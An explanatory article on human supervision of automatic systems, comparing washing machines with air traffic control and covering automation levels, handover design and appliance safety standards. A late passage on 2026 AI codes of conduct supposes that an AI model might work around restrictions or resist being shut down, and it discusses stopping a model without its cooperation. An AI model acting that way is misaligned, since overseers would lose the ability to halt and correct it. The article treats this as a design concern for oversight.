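# Human supervision of automatic systems that work alone but can hand control back

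## What supervising an automatic machine involves

In supervisory control, a machine runs a task by itself while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Most people do this at home, for example with a washing machine. They load it, pick a program, press start and leave the room. The machine fills, heats, tumbles, drains and spins without help for an hour or two, and they come back when it has finished or stopped with a fault. Engineers also use the term for much more demanding work, such as running a power station or directing a robot on the seabed.

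En-route air traffic controllers, who look after aircraft between airports, also have automatic help, but they cannot leave the room. In the United States they work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose regional centers divide the sky into blocks called sectors. The basic crew of a sector, under the FAA's *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers*, is one radar controller, who talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart, and one radar associate, who takes on supporting tasks. Hall, Grigg and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analyses of Air Traffic Management (ATM) Workforce*, divided the work of these two positions into 368 tasks, drawing on about 60 hours of observation at the centers in Seattle, Oakland and Miami.

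A computer does part of the looking ahead. All 20 en-route centers in the continental United States use the system described in the FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)*, which processes radar and flight data and displays them to the controller. One of its functions, the conflict probe, predicts each aircraft's path from the flight plan, the radar track, the forecast wind and the aircraft's performance, and raises an alert when two predicted paths conflict, as the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools* explains.

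Whether both cases count as supervisory control depends on the definition. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict one and a broad one. Under the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop by sensing the state of the world, acting, sensing the result and acting again, with only occasional adjustment from a person. A washing machine does this when it heats water to 40 degrees. Under the broad definition, the computer need only turn raw data into a digested display, or a short command into detailed actions, even without immediate feedback. The conflict probe fits only the broad definition because it takes over some of the controller's monitoring but doesn't move the aircraft, which pilots do on the controller's instructions.

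The arrangement can also be very simple. In Sheridan and Hennessy's minimal example, an elevator operator sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing.

### The six functions

The supervisor is whoever oversees the machine, whatever their job title. The usual breakdown of the supervisor's job comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, who lists six functions in *Automation*: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning.

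Planning means deciding what should happen and which parts of it to leave to the machine. The person with the laundry separates the wool from the cotton and decides that the towels can be washed at 60 degrees. The controller looks at the flights heading for the sector and decides which should climb first. Before she changes a flight's route or altitude, she can use a function called trial planning to check the change against the predicted paths of other aircraft. The FAA tells controllers to use it, when their other duties allow, to solve predicted conflicts and answer pilots' requests.

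Programming means putting the plan into terms that the machine can use. At home, this means setting a dial, adding detergent and pressing a button, which takes a minute. The controller does it all day. The FAA's *Section 13. Automation- En Route* requires her to enter the new altitude in the computer each time she clears an aircraft to an altitude that differs from the one on file. If she forgets, the computer may keep predicting from the old altitude, and in that case its alerts, or the lack of them, will be based on the wrong altitude.

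Monitoring a washing machine takes almost no attention. The user may half listen for a change in the noise, and many people go out while it runs. The controller has to scan actively for alerts. She also has to keep predictions separate from observations, since the FAA forbids her to substitute a predicted position for a radar one. And she has to monitor the tool itself. The conflict probe keeps running when current wind forecasts are missing or the link to a neighboring center fails. She is then supposed to bear in mind that its alerts may be inaccurate, and she has to judge for herself by how much.

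Diagnosing begins when something looks wrong. A washing machine stops with the drum full of water and a code on its panel. The user looks up the code and finds a blocked filter or a kinked hose, or finds nothing and calls a repairer. The delay doesn't harm the laundry. When a conflict alert appears on the controller's screen, however, the FAA requires her to evaluate the reason for it without delay. Two aircraft may be on converging paths, or somebody may have forgotten to enter an altitude. Sheridan and Hennessy listed five functions and did not include diagnosis as a separate one. The list of six is more useful because working out what has happened can take longer than fixing it.

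The next task is intervening. A handover is any transfer of control from the machine to the person. An intervention is a handover that the person starts without being asked, and a takeover request is a signal from the machine requesting a handover. The fault code on the washing machine is a takeover request, though not an urgent one. Pressing "cancel" after noticing a red sock among the sheets is an intervention. The controller intervenes by radio, telling a pilot to turn, climb or descend, although this isn't strictly a handover because the computer never had control of the aircraft. She may instead decide that the alert needs no further attention and suppress it. The FAA treats the computer entry that suppresses an alert as an acknowledgment of it and as a statement that she has taken or will take appropriate action.

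Supervisors use what they learn to plan the next round. The user discovers that the machine creeps across the floor on its fastest spin and picks a slower one next time. The controller learns which alerts usually come to nothing. Both are finding out how far to trust the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that a supervisor's behavior depends on how trustworthy the machine seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Someone who trusts it too little keeps checking on it and may end up doing the job by hand. Someone who trusts it too much has few chances to learn otherwise if the machine rarely fails.

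The supervisor also performs these functions at different intervals. In Sheridan and Hennessy's scheme, the supervisor makes small adjustments very frequently while monitoring, less often returns from intervening to giving new instructions, and applies lessons to planning only at long intervals. With a washing machine, most of this work takes a minute at the start and a minute at the end.

### Origins in air traffic control and remote manipulation

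Psychologists were asking how to divide work between people and machines before there was much automation to supervise. In 1951 a group of ten, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, reported to the US Air Navigation Development Board on the air traffic system of the future. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) sketched four possibilities. The system could be fully automatic, automatic with a human monitor, or semi-automatic, with people performing certain critical functions. Or people could keep controlling traffic themselves, with better displays and computers to help them.

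To help choose, they compared people with machines. They concluded that people were better at picking up faint signals, recognizing an object from any angle, improvising, recalling what was relevant from long experience, and reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. Machines were better at speed, power, routine work, calculation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. The comparison became famous, though parts of it are now outdated. The group was writing about the machines of 1951 and said that nobody could foresee what engineers might build later. They also conceded that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and the first item on their list of recommended work was research on the relative abilities of people and machines.

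The warning about monitoring from Fitts and colleagues has lasted better. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. They argued that, as a rule, machines should monitor people, and they wanted equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute this and thought that experiments could settle it. Today's conflict alert does part of what Fitts's group wanted. It checks the controller's work and warns of conflicts but does not prevent them, so in an en-route center the controller and the automatic system supervise each other.

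The idea of supervisory control developed from a different problem, operating a mechanical arm from very far away. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, writing in IEEE Spectrum (1967), started from what operators do when they see the results of their movements late. They make a move, wait for the picture to catch up, and then make the next. This method is accurate, but the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to the delay. The round-trip delay averages 2.6 seconds for an arm on the Moon and is at least 188 seconds for one on Mars. A job of 20 moves would therefore involve 52 seconds of waiting with the arm on the Moon and more than an hour with it on Mars.

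Ferrell and Sheridan's solution was to give the distant arm its own computer. The operator sends a short-range goal and the computer senses and corrects on the spot, so the operator waits through the long delay once per goal instead of once per movement. The operator is still needed, partly because a machine that plans for itself has so many possibilities to search. Suppose a pair of jaws, open or closed, works on a grid of ten by ten positions that also holds two blocks. The jaws have 2 × 100 possible states and each block has 100, so the whole arrangement has 200 × 100 × 100, or two million. If the operator tells the computer to move block B out of the way and only then to move block A, the computer instead has two problems of 200 × 100 states, each a hundredth the size of the original.

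An experiment from the same laboratory at MIT, also described in IEEE Spectrum, showed an early case of operators distrusting automation. Operators of a simulated arm could call up automatic routines for parts of a task, and the display went dark while a routine ran. The routines eventually reduced the number of commands, but when the routines had bugs, the operators kept switching the display back on to check that the system was still working.

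Undersea work posed a similar problem. Divers were reaching depths where work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot that could be trusted to do an unfamiliar job alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the research on undersea vehicles that a person operates from a distance, including how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. A program written at MIT around that time illustrates how the operator and the machine can divide the work. The operator places the gripper on a nut, and the arm turns the nut half a turn and pulls. If the resistance is above a set force, the nut is still on the bolt and the arm repeats the turn. If it is below that force, the nut is free and the arm returns control to the operator.

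### Ten levels, and three phrases about loops

Engineers usually credit Sheridan and Verplank with a ten-step scale for the level of automation, meaning how much of a decision or action people leave to the machine. The version below is adapted from the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), with simpler wording and added everyday examples.

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
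|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | Washing a shirt by hand |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | The program dial of a washing machine |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A navigation app that shows three routes |
| 4 | Suggests one | A dashboard arrow that recommends a gear |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A phone update that waits for a tap on "install" |
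| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | A computer that counts down to a restart |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | A backup program that sends a notice after each run |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | A spam filter with a folder the user can open |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | A washing machine in mid-cycle, with fault codes |
| 10 | Acts, and ignores the person | An airbag |

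The washing machine appears in the table twice because each level describes a task, and one machine may do several tasks. The conflict probe is harder to place. It does a lot of work but makes no decisions, so it ranks near the bottom of a scale of decisions. The National Research Council recognized this difficulty and proposed a separate scale for gathering and processing information, on which a tool like the probe ranks much higher. The Council also warned that the levels are only qualitative, so level 8 should not be read as twice level 4.

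The scale also does not measure time or stakes. Level 6 applies whether a person has two seconds or a day to veto an action. As for stakes, the Council would keep tasks with uncertain results at the lower levels. One example is a computer sending an instruction to an aircraft for a controller, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly, whereas passing an aircraft on to the next controller has predictable results.

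In ordinary discussion, people often refer to the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting instead of the ten levels. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until she does something, as at levels 1 to 5. She is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while she watches and can stop it. This corresponds roughly to levels 6 and 7, though people define the boundaries differently.

"Out of the loop" has two meanings. It can describe a design in which the machine acts and nobody is in a position to stop it, as with the airbag. It can also describe a person who is still officially in charge but has lost situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The washing machine's owner is out of the loop in the first sense while at the shops, and this usually does no harm. A controller who is still on duty but has stopped following the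 traffic is out of the loop in the second sense. This is more worrying because the rest of the system still depends on her.

### Why one supervisor can leave the room

The two supervisors perform the same six functions, but the tasks differ, which is why one of them may go out and the other may not.

The most obvious difference between a washing machine and air traffic control is how long a fault can wait. A washing machine that stops in mid-cycle can usually stand for hours with no harm beyond musty towels. Leaks and fires cannot wait, and manufacturers deal with those in the design of the machine. Air traffic controllers must keep aircraft at least three to five miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to Flying's *Separation Standards*. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so if they are at the same altitude and five miles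 apart when somebody notices, 20 seconds remain before they meet. The time available is the interval between a failure and the last moment at which anyone can still prevent harm. The recovery time is how long the person needs to notice the failure, understand it and bring the task back under control. The conflict probe is valuable because it can warn the controller while the time available is still longer than the recovery time.

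The washing machine also has a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without causing harm. It can stop and drain its water. An air traffic system has no safe state while aircraft are in the air. Fitts and colleagues observed that an airborne plane must keep flying and therefore keep going somewhere. A controller can send it to circle in a holding pattern, but it burns fuel there and still needs separation from everything else. If the controller's radar or flight data fail, the FAA has the center switch to other automation or to procedures that don't use radar, and the traffic keeps moving during the switch.

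Supervisors also differ in how many things they have to watch. The person at home has one machine doing one load, while a controller has a sector full of aircraft whose positions relative to one another matter. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, since *n* aircraft make *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Most pairs are far apart and need no thought, but a person or a computer has to check that they are. Computers are good at such exhaustive checking, which is a strong reason to have the probe. It is also a reason the controller would struggle to do the probe's work by hand if it failed on a busy afternoon.

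A mistake with the washing machine mostly affects the person who made it, or at worst the neighbors downstairs. The controller's mistakes affect passengers and crews, who did not choose her tools, cannot see her screen, and cannot tell whether she is paying attention. A person may reasonably take chances with her own laundry, but the same attitude would be unacceptable in a controller, even if her tools failed less often than the washing machine does.

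Many machines mix these features. A car can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight, but its driver may have only seconds to act and shares the road with strangers. This makes it hard to settle the supervisor's right role, and designers have taken three main views. Some think a person should stay in charge, with the authority and information to overrule the machine. Others think the machine should be able to reach a safe state without human help, because help may come too late or not at all. A third group thinks the person should keep doing part of the work, since someone who has only been watching is poorly prepared to take over.

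## The case for keeping a person in charge

One reason to keep a person in charge is that designers must decide in advance how a machine will behave in situations they may not have imagined. A construction worker with a backhoe once cut power to the radar facility that directs air traffic around New York's airports. In a 1998 study of air traffic automation for the FAA, the National Research Council doubted that any analyst would have predicted this, let alone estimated its probability. Engineers calculate a system's reliability by listing possible failures, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities, so a result such as 0.997 covers only the failures they listed.

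A person supervising a system can respond to what has actually happened. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes how ground controllers on the Apollo flights several times had to "fool the computer" with nonstandard instructions to get around bugs and failures. They could do so only because the system accepted commands that nobody had planned for. A designer who blocks every irregular command to prevent mistakes also blocks this kind of workaround.

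Unforeseen events justify keeping a person in charge only if the person would handle them better than the machine, and the 1997 panel was less sure of this than its conclusions suggest. It called people more flexible and creative than automation, and thought automation was especially far from being able to detect its own failures. But it also wrote that "humans are not known for their reliability; machines are." The argument is therefore strongest where surprises are common and the person has the time and knowledge to deal with them, and it weakens as machines get better at handling unfamiliar situations.

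A second argument concerns responsibility. Charles Billings, a NASA scientist, made it in 1991 under the name human-centered automation. Pilots are responsible for the safety of a flight and controllers for keeping aircraft apart, so Billings argued that they must be in command. To command, they must be involved and informed, which requires the machine to behave predictably and let them monitor it. The National Research Council interpreted this in 1997 as ruling out both automation levels 9 and 10 for complex judgments and relieving controllers of responsibility for keeping aircraft apart.

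A person can be in command without approving every step. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit computers, distinguished a machine's autonomy from its authority. A machine has autonomy if it carries out many operations after one instruction, and authority if people cannot override what it does. A washing machine has a lot of autonomy but very little authority, apart from the lock that keeps the door shut while the drum is full. Airliners differ in how much authority their computers have. The Airbus A320's computers keep the aircraft within limits of speed and attitude, and the crew can override them only by switching some of them off. The MD-11 and the Boeing 777 have softer limits that the crew can push through. Someone who wants a person in charge can therefore accept a lot of autonomy in a machine but should be wary of giving it authority.

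The term "human-centered" is much looser than this. The 1997 panel listed 18 things people meant by it, including making the operator's job easier, keeping her informed and reducing her errors, and noted that these aims often conflict. For example, giving a controller all the available information does not make her job easier.

### How far the machine may go

In 1998, the National Research Council turned this view into a design rule. It reasoned that public safety requires a controller who can step in when software partly fails and take over manually when the automation fails completely. The Council recommended highly automated decisions for tasks with little uncertainty and risk, but for tasks with more of both, it recommended that the machine at most suggest a preferred action, which is level 4 on the ten-step scale.

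The National Research Council also advised that the controller should carry out the machine's suggestion herself, by hand or by voice, because this would encourage her to review it. For the same reason, it advised that an aircraft's flight computer should not load a digital instruction from the ground until the pilot actively chooses to load it.

The Council accepts higher levels of automation if designers can prevent the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and can provide a way to recover from failure. The recommendations chapter applies this condition to automation above the level of suggestion, but the summary applies it to automation "at or above" that level. Under the summary's wording, a tool that only makes suggestions needs these protections too.

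The rule pairs uncertainty with risk, so it is also unclear about cases where one is high and the other is low. If two aircraft are seconds from colliding, for example, the stakes are enormous but the remedy is obvious. One should climb and the other descend, and the danger lies mainly in delay. Designers who follow the rule literally could use it to justify either automating that decision or leaving it to a person.

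### A separate level for each function

Three members of the Council's panel, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, developed the approach into a method in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The panel had used separate scales for information, decisions and actions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the handling of information into gathering and analysis, which gave four functions. A designer picks a level of automation for each function, then checks how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, and changes the level if the effects are bad. She then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be, and adjusts again.

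Suppose a designer wants to extend the conflict probe so that it also helps solve the conflicts it predicts. The method might lead her to the following design.

| Function | What the tool could do | Level chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect radar tracks, flight plans and wind forecasts | High, with a warning when a source is missing |
| Analyzing it | Predict paths, compare every pair, rank the conflicts | High, with an estimate of confidence |
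| Deciding | Propose a turn, climb or descent | Medium: one suggestion or a few |
| Acting | Send the instruction to the aircraft | Low: the controller speaks to the pilot |

The top two rows are easy to justify because the computer is better at exhaustive checking, and a mistake in its analysis can affect an aircraft's movement only if the controller fails to catch it. The warning and the confidence estimate help her catch such mistakes. In 1998, the National Research Council listed both among the features of advanced information tools, along with filtering out irrelevant aircraft and accepting requests in ordinary language.

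Decision aids are harder to judge, because a suggestion reduces workload but may also reduce understanding. The National Research Council cited an early study by Whitfield and colleagues (1980) in which air traffic controllers tended to use the computer's solutions when they were busy and short of time, and said they lost their mental picture of the traffic. This is a reason to show a few alternatives, or to have the controller look at the conflict before seeing the computer's solution.

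False alarms are a strong reason not to automate further. The 1997 panel considered a warning system that detects 99.9 percent of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 5.94 percent of safe situations. If one situation in a thousand is hazardous, only about one alarm in 59 is genuine. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on the conflict probe. But if a tool with that record acted on its own alarms, it would turn 58 aircraft unnecessarily for each one that needed to turn, and each unnecessary turn might create a new conflict. A controller can dismiss most of the alarms at a glance, but she may also learn to dismiss genuine ones.

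Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's method leaves the choice of automation level to the designer's judgment. Two competent designers could weigh workload against awareness differently and end up a level or two apart. The method also allows for high automation of risky decisions when a person has no time to respond.

### What the machine must offer

A person who is formally in charge can do little unless she can at least stop or override the machine. The National Research Council warned that "pulling the plug" may take longer than the process allows, so the control has to be within reach and act quickly. It should also be hard to use by accident. The panel suggested covers over switches, a request for confirmation or, in some cases, a test of the person's fitness before she can override the machine. All of these take time, so they suit a chemical plant better than a car.

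The person in charge also needs to know what the machine is doing. Many machines have modes, in which the same control has different effects. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. On early A320s, pilots used one knob to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed. The display showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 880 feet per minute, so a pilot who meant to set that angle but was in the vertical speed mode would descend almost four times as fast as intended. In January 1992 an A320 descended at about 3,300 feet per minute into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but confusion between these modes was among their leading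 explanations.

Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), explained why the problem grows as machines become more capable. A simple machine changes mode only when somebody tells it to, so the operator can keep track of the mode by remembering what she did. Cockpit computers also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a target altitude, so remembering her own actions is no longer enough. Designers can help by making each mode change easy to notice and by showing what the machine will do next.

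An automatic system can also mask a problem while in the right mode. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the trouble with automation was often poor feedback rather than too much automation. One of his cases was a Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could do no more, and the aircraft then rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Norman argued that a human copilot would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. He proposed that automatic systems give this sort of running commentary without overwhelming the crew.

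The third requirement, bumpless transfer, comes from control engineering. It means that the output doesn't jump when control switches between machine and person. Consider a controller that heats a tank of liquid by opening a steam valve. It calculates the opening in percent as

*u* = 5*e* + *I*

where *e* is the number of degrees by which the liquid is below its target. *I* is a running total that grows by one point per minute for each degree of error. With the liquid at its target of 80 degrees, *e* is zero, *I* is 62 and the valve is 62 percent open.

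Suppose a valve is 62 percent open under automatic control when an operator switches to manual. If the manual knob is still at 30 from its last use, the valve drops to 30 percent at once, although the operator only wanted to take over. Designers can prevent this by making the manual setting follow the automatic one while the machine is in control, so that the operator starts at 62.

Switching back to automatic can be worse. Say the operator reduces the valve to 55 percent and the liquid spends ten minutes at 78 degrees. If the controller has kept adding up the error, its running total, *I*, has risen by 20 to 82. On returning to automatic, the controller calculates 5 × 2 + 82 and suddenly opens the valve to 92 percent. To prevent this, the designer has the controller reset *I* to 55 − 10, or 45, at the moment of transfer. The output then starts at 10 + 45 = 55, where the operator left it,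 and rises by two points per minute.

The same principle applies when a driver takes the steering wheel from a computer in the middle of a bend. But bumpless transfer passes on only the position of a control, not the reason for it. In Norman's 747, a perfectly smooth switch would have given the captain a large correction to the left but no indication that an engine had lost power.

### The view in 2026

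The FAA is putting this view into practice with its newest planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which entered limited use around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion hours or days ahead. *Feds to debut AI air traffic tool at BWI, DC airports* (Zawodny, 2026) reports that it begins with the region's three main airports. The FAA plans to extend it nationwide.

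SMART recommends routes and departure times but does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations before they take effect. The "conflicts" it looks for are mostly clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many flights due at an airport during a storm, rather than the pairs of converging aircraft that the conflict probe detects. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states explicitly that controllers keep the job of separating aircraft. Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union, also said in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* that "humans will separate airplanes."

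Under the four-function method, SMART is highly automated in gathering and analyzing information, makes suggestions at around level 4 and leaves action to people. That fits the Council's rule. Flyways, a tool Alaska Airlines has used since 2021, divides the work in a similar way. One of the airline's managers said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that Flyways suggests more efficient routes but does not decide them.

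How much control the FAA's staff have depends on what their review involves. Nobody can rework a forecast from 200 data streams by hand, but reviewers can judge whether a recommendation is plausible and whether it overlooks something they know. With hours or days to do this, they have a far better chance of succeeding than a controller responding to a conflict alert. The tool will still influence controllers' work without giving them instructions, because it helps determine which flights reach them and when. People familiar with the project described it to The Air Current as a distinct shift from today's "human-centric, reactive" structure. So far the shift is mainly from reacting to planning, and people still make the decisions.

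Technology companies have begun to apply the same principle to AI models that carry out tasks on computers. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

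Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October that a company should treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He also argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

These proposals go beyond the aviation version by also covering how the machine responds to being overridden. An autopilot has no plan that an override could frustrate, so its designers only need to make the switch work. An AI model pursuing a task might find a way around obstacles, including restrictions, so Microsoft wants the model itself to accept being shut down. A company that relied on this alone would be trusting the model to allow its own supervision, so it also needs a way to stop the model without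 its cooperation.

Stopping a model is only part of taking over from it. If somebody halts a model halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, some records may be in both places and some in neither. The person then needs a readable account of what the model has finished, and preferably a way to undo it.

### Do levels tell designers enough?

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the whole approach of choosing a level of automation from a table. The first half of the title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at," the kind of list that Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. Dekker and Woods objected to the assumption that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave everything else unchanged. Automation creates new work, such as setting up the machine and interpreting its behavior, and it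 changes what people are good and bad at. In their view, designers who use such a table learn how much to automate but not how the person and the machine will work together.

In a 1997 report, the National Research Council acknowledged that the approach of Fitts and colleagues had not produced an effective procedure for dividing tasks between people and machines in 45 years. A year later it nevertheless recommended that human strengths and vulnerabilities should guide the choice of what to automate.

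Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Coactive Design* (2014). They start from how people and machines depend on each other during a task. For each part of the work, the designer asks who can do it, who could help, and what each would need from the other. The designer then uses the answers to set requirements that each side can observe, predict and influence the other's actions.

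The conflict tool shows why this might matter. "Level 4" means that the tool suggests one maneuver. Two Level 4 tools could still differ in whether the controller can see why the tool chose a left turn, whether she can tell it to keep an aircraft out of a storm, and whether it registers that she has already instructed the pilot to climb. One could be far easier to work with than the other.

Defenders of levels reasonably reply that the choice of level has measurable effects. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed, and this harm was most likely once automation moved from analyzing information to choosing actions. The Council had drawn its line close to that point 16 years earlier. Mica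 Endsley, who has studied situation awareness since the 1980s, added in 2018 that designers always have to decide how much to hand to the machine, so level remains one important choice among several.

Both sides seem right about different stages of design. Levels help in deciding whether a machine should be allowed to act on its own judgment, and a regulator can write a rule about them. They don't help much in designing the screen where a controller has to understand the machine's suggestion. Billings's own principles cover both stages, since they require that a person be in command, that the person can tell what the machine is going to do, and that the machine has information about what the person intends.

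However, more cooperation between people and machines would not solve the problem of speed. Early in the development of nuclear reactors, engineers agreed that certain safety actions after a loss of coolant had to be fully automatic, because operators were too slow and undependable under stress. The National Research Council reported in 1997 that the industry had later made it standard practice to automate any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event. During those ten minutes, the operator watches without touching the controls.

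## The case for machines that make themselves safe

The second view of supervisory control extends the nuclear industry's ten-minute rule indefinitely. If people are free to leave a machine alone, nobody's safety should depend on their coming back quickly. The machine has to detect its own faults, reach a safe state and stay in it. Someone may restart, repair or redirect it afterwards, but no harm follows if that takes a few days.

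The best argument for this view is that a manufacturer controls the machine but has almost no control over the supervisor. As an invented example, suppose a million washing machines each run four loads a week, and one load in a million produces a fault that could start a fire. That makes about 208 such faults a year. If the owners are awake and close enough to deal with half of them, 104 remain, and an instruction leaflet will do little about those. A cut-out that catches 99 percent of the 208 faults leaves about two. In a small aircraft, the emergency may be that the only pilot has lost consciousness, which leaves no supervisor to take over.

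The view also requires less of the machine than it may seem to. A washing machine with a blocked filter only has to stop safely. It doesn't have to clear the filter, finish the load or work out what went wrong. Stopping safely is much easier than coping with everything, so even a cheap appliance can do it.

### How a washing machine protects itself

A front-loading washing machine locks its door before it starts. In one common design, an electric heater warms a two-metal strip, which bends and moves a pin into the latch. The same movement closes a switch in the motor's power supply, so the drum cannot turn while the door is unlocked. If the power fails, the strip takes a minute or two to cool and straighten, so the door stays locked while the drum coasts to a halt.

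The machine measures its water level by the pressure of air trapped in a narrow tube. Water rising in the tub compresses the air, adding about one kilopascal of pressure for every 10 centimeters of water. Below a certain pressure, the heating element cannot switch on, because it might be dry. Above a much higher pressure, the drain pump starts, regardless of the stage of the program. If the inlet valve has jammed open, the pump may only keep pace with the incoming water, so some machines have a second valve at the tap, which closes when a float in the base of the machine detects a leak.

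The temperature sensor that the control uses to switch off the heat can also reveal faults, because heating takes a predictable time. A two-kilowatt element needs about 14 minutes to heat ten liters of water from 20 to 60 degrees Celsius. If the reading hasn't moved after ten minutes, something is wrong with the element, the sensor or the water supply. If the control itself fails with the element on, a thermal fuse cuts the current at a fixed temperature without any software.

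Spinning produces the largest forces. An object of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the axis of a drum turning at *ω* radians per second pulls outward with a force of *mrω²*. Half a kilogram of unbalanced wet towel, 25 centimeters from the axis, pulls with about 14 newtons at 100 revolutions per minute. At 1,400 revolutions per minute the force is 196 times as large, or about 2,700 newtons, roughly the weight of 270 kilograms. The machine therefore tests the load at low speed, where an uneven load makes the motor speed up and slow down within each turn. If the variation is too large, the drum tumbles the laundry again to spread it out. After several failed attempts the machine spins slowly or not at all, which leaves the laundry wet.

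When a fault persists, the machine turns off the motor and the heat, closes the inlet valve, pumps out the water if it can and displays an error code. If the pump has failed, the machine stays full with the door locked, which is inconvenient but safe. It then stays off until somebody restarts it, because a jammed motor that cooled down and restarted by itself could overheat dozens of times in an afternoon.

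### What the standards require and what fire services advise

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main safety standards for household appliances. IEC 60335-1 covers appliances in general, and IEC 60335-2-7 adds rules for washing machines. The general standard requires manufacturers to prevent abnormal or careless use from causing fires, electric shocks or dangerous mechanical damage, as far as practicable.

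Test engineers check this by causing faults deliberately. They short-circuit components and stop the program at moments when stopping could cause trouble. They hold the inlet valve open for 15 minutes after the tub starts to overflow, unless a second device shuts off the water first. A machine that floods the floor can still pass, as long as the water doesn't make the electrical insulation fail.

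The general standard has stricter rules for plastics in appliances that run unattended. Plastic within three millimeters of a connection that carries more than 0.2 amperes must resist ignition by a wire glowing at 850 degrees. A loose connection can overheat without any sensor detecting it, so the material around it has to keep the heat from starting a fire. When users start an appliance remotely, for example from a phone, they must set the running time in advance, unless the appliance switches itself off at the end of its cycle or can run indefinitely without danger.

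Software needs its own rules because it can fail without any visible damage. IEC 60730, the standard for automatic controls, sorts control functions into three classes. Safety does not depend on Class A functions. Class B functions keep an appliance from becoming unsafe, and Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosions. A washing machine's door lock is a typical Class B function, so its software has to keep checking the chip it runs on. It writes patterns to memory and reads them back, compares the stored program with a checksum, and compares the processor's clock with a second source of time. A separate timer, called a watchdog, restarts the processor unless the program resets the timer at regular intervals. Test engineers also repeat abnormal-use tests with a fault in the protective circuit, to check that one broken component does not remove the protection.

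Even so, British fire services, including the London Fire Brigade, advise people not to run washing machines, tumble dryers or dishwashers while they are asleep or out, citing the machines' high wattage, friction and motors. The standards reduce the risk of fire but don't eliminate it. Engineers test samples, so they can't see what ten years of wear or a bad batch of parts will do. In December 2019 Whirlpool announced a recall of up to 519,000 Hotpoint and Indesit washing machines in the United Kingdom because the door lock, which protects people from the drum, had a component that could overheat and cause a fire when the heating element came on.

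A person at home is there mainly to smell the smoke, get everyone out and call for help, rather than to save the machine. But that is still a quick rescue, so even the washing machine falls slightly short of this view's strict test.

### Stopping a car, a train and an aircraft

SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a scale of automation for cars that differs from the ten-step scale. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 car needs no help from a driver as long as it stays within its operating limits, which are the conditions its designers intend it to handle alone, such as particular roads, speeds and weather.

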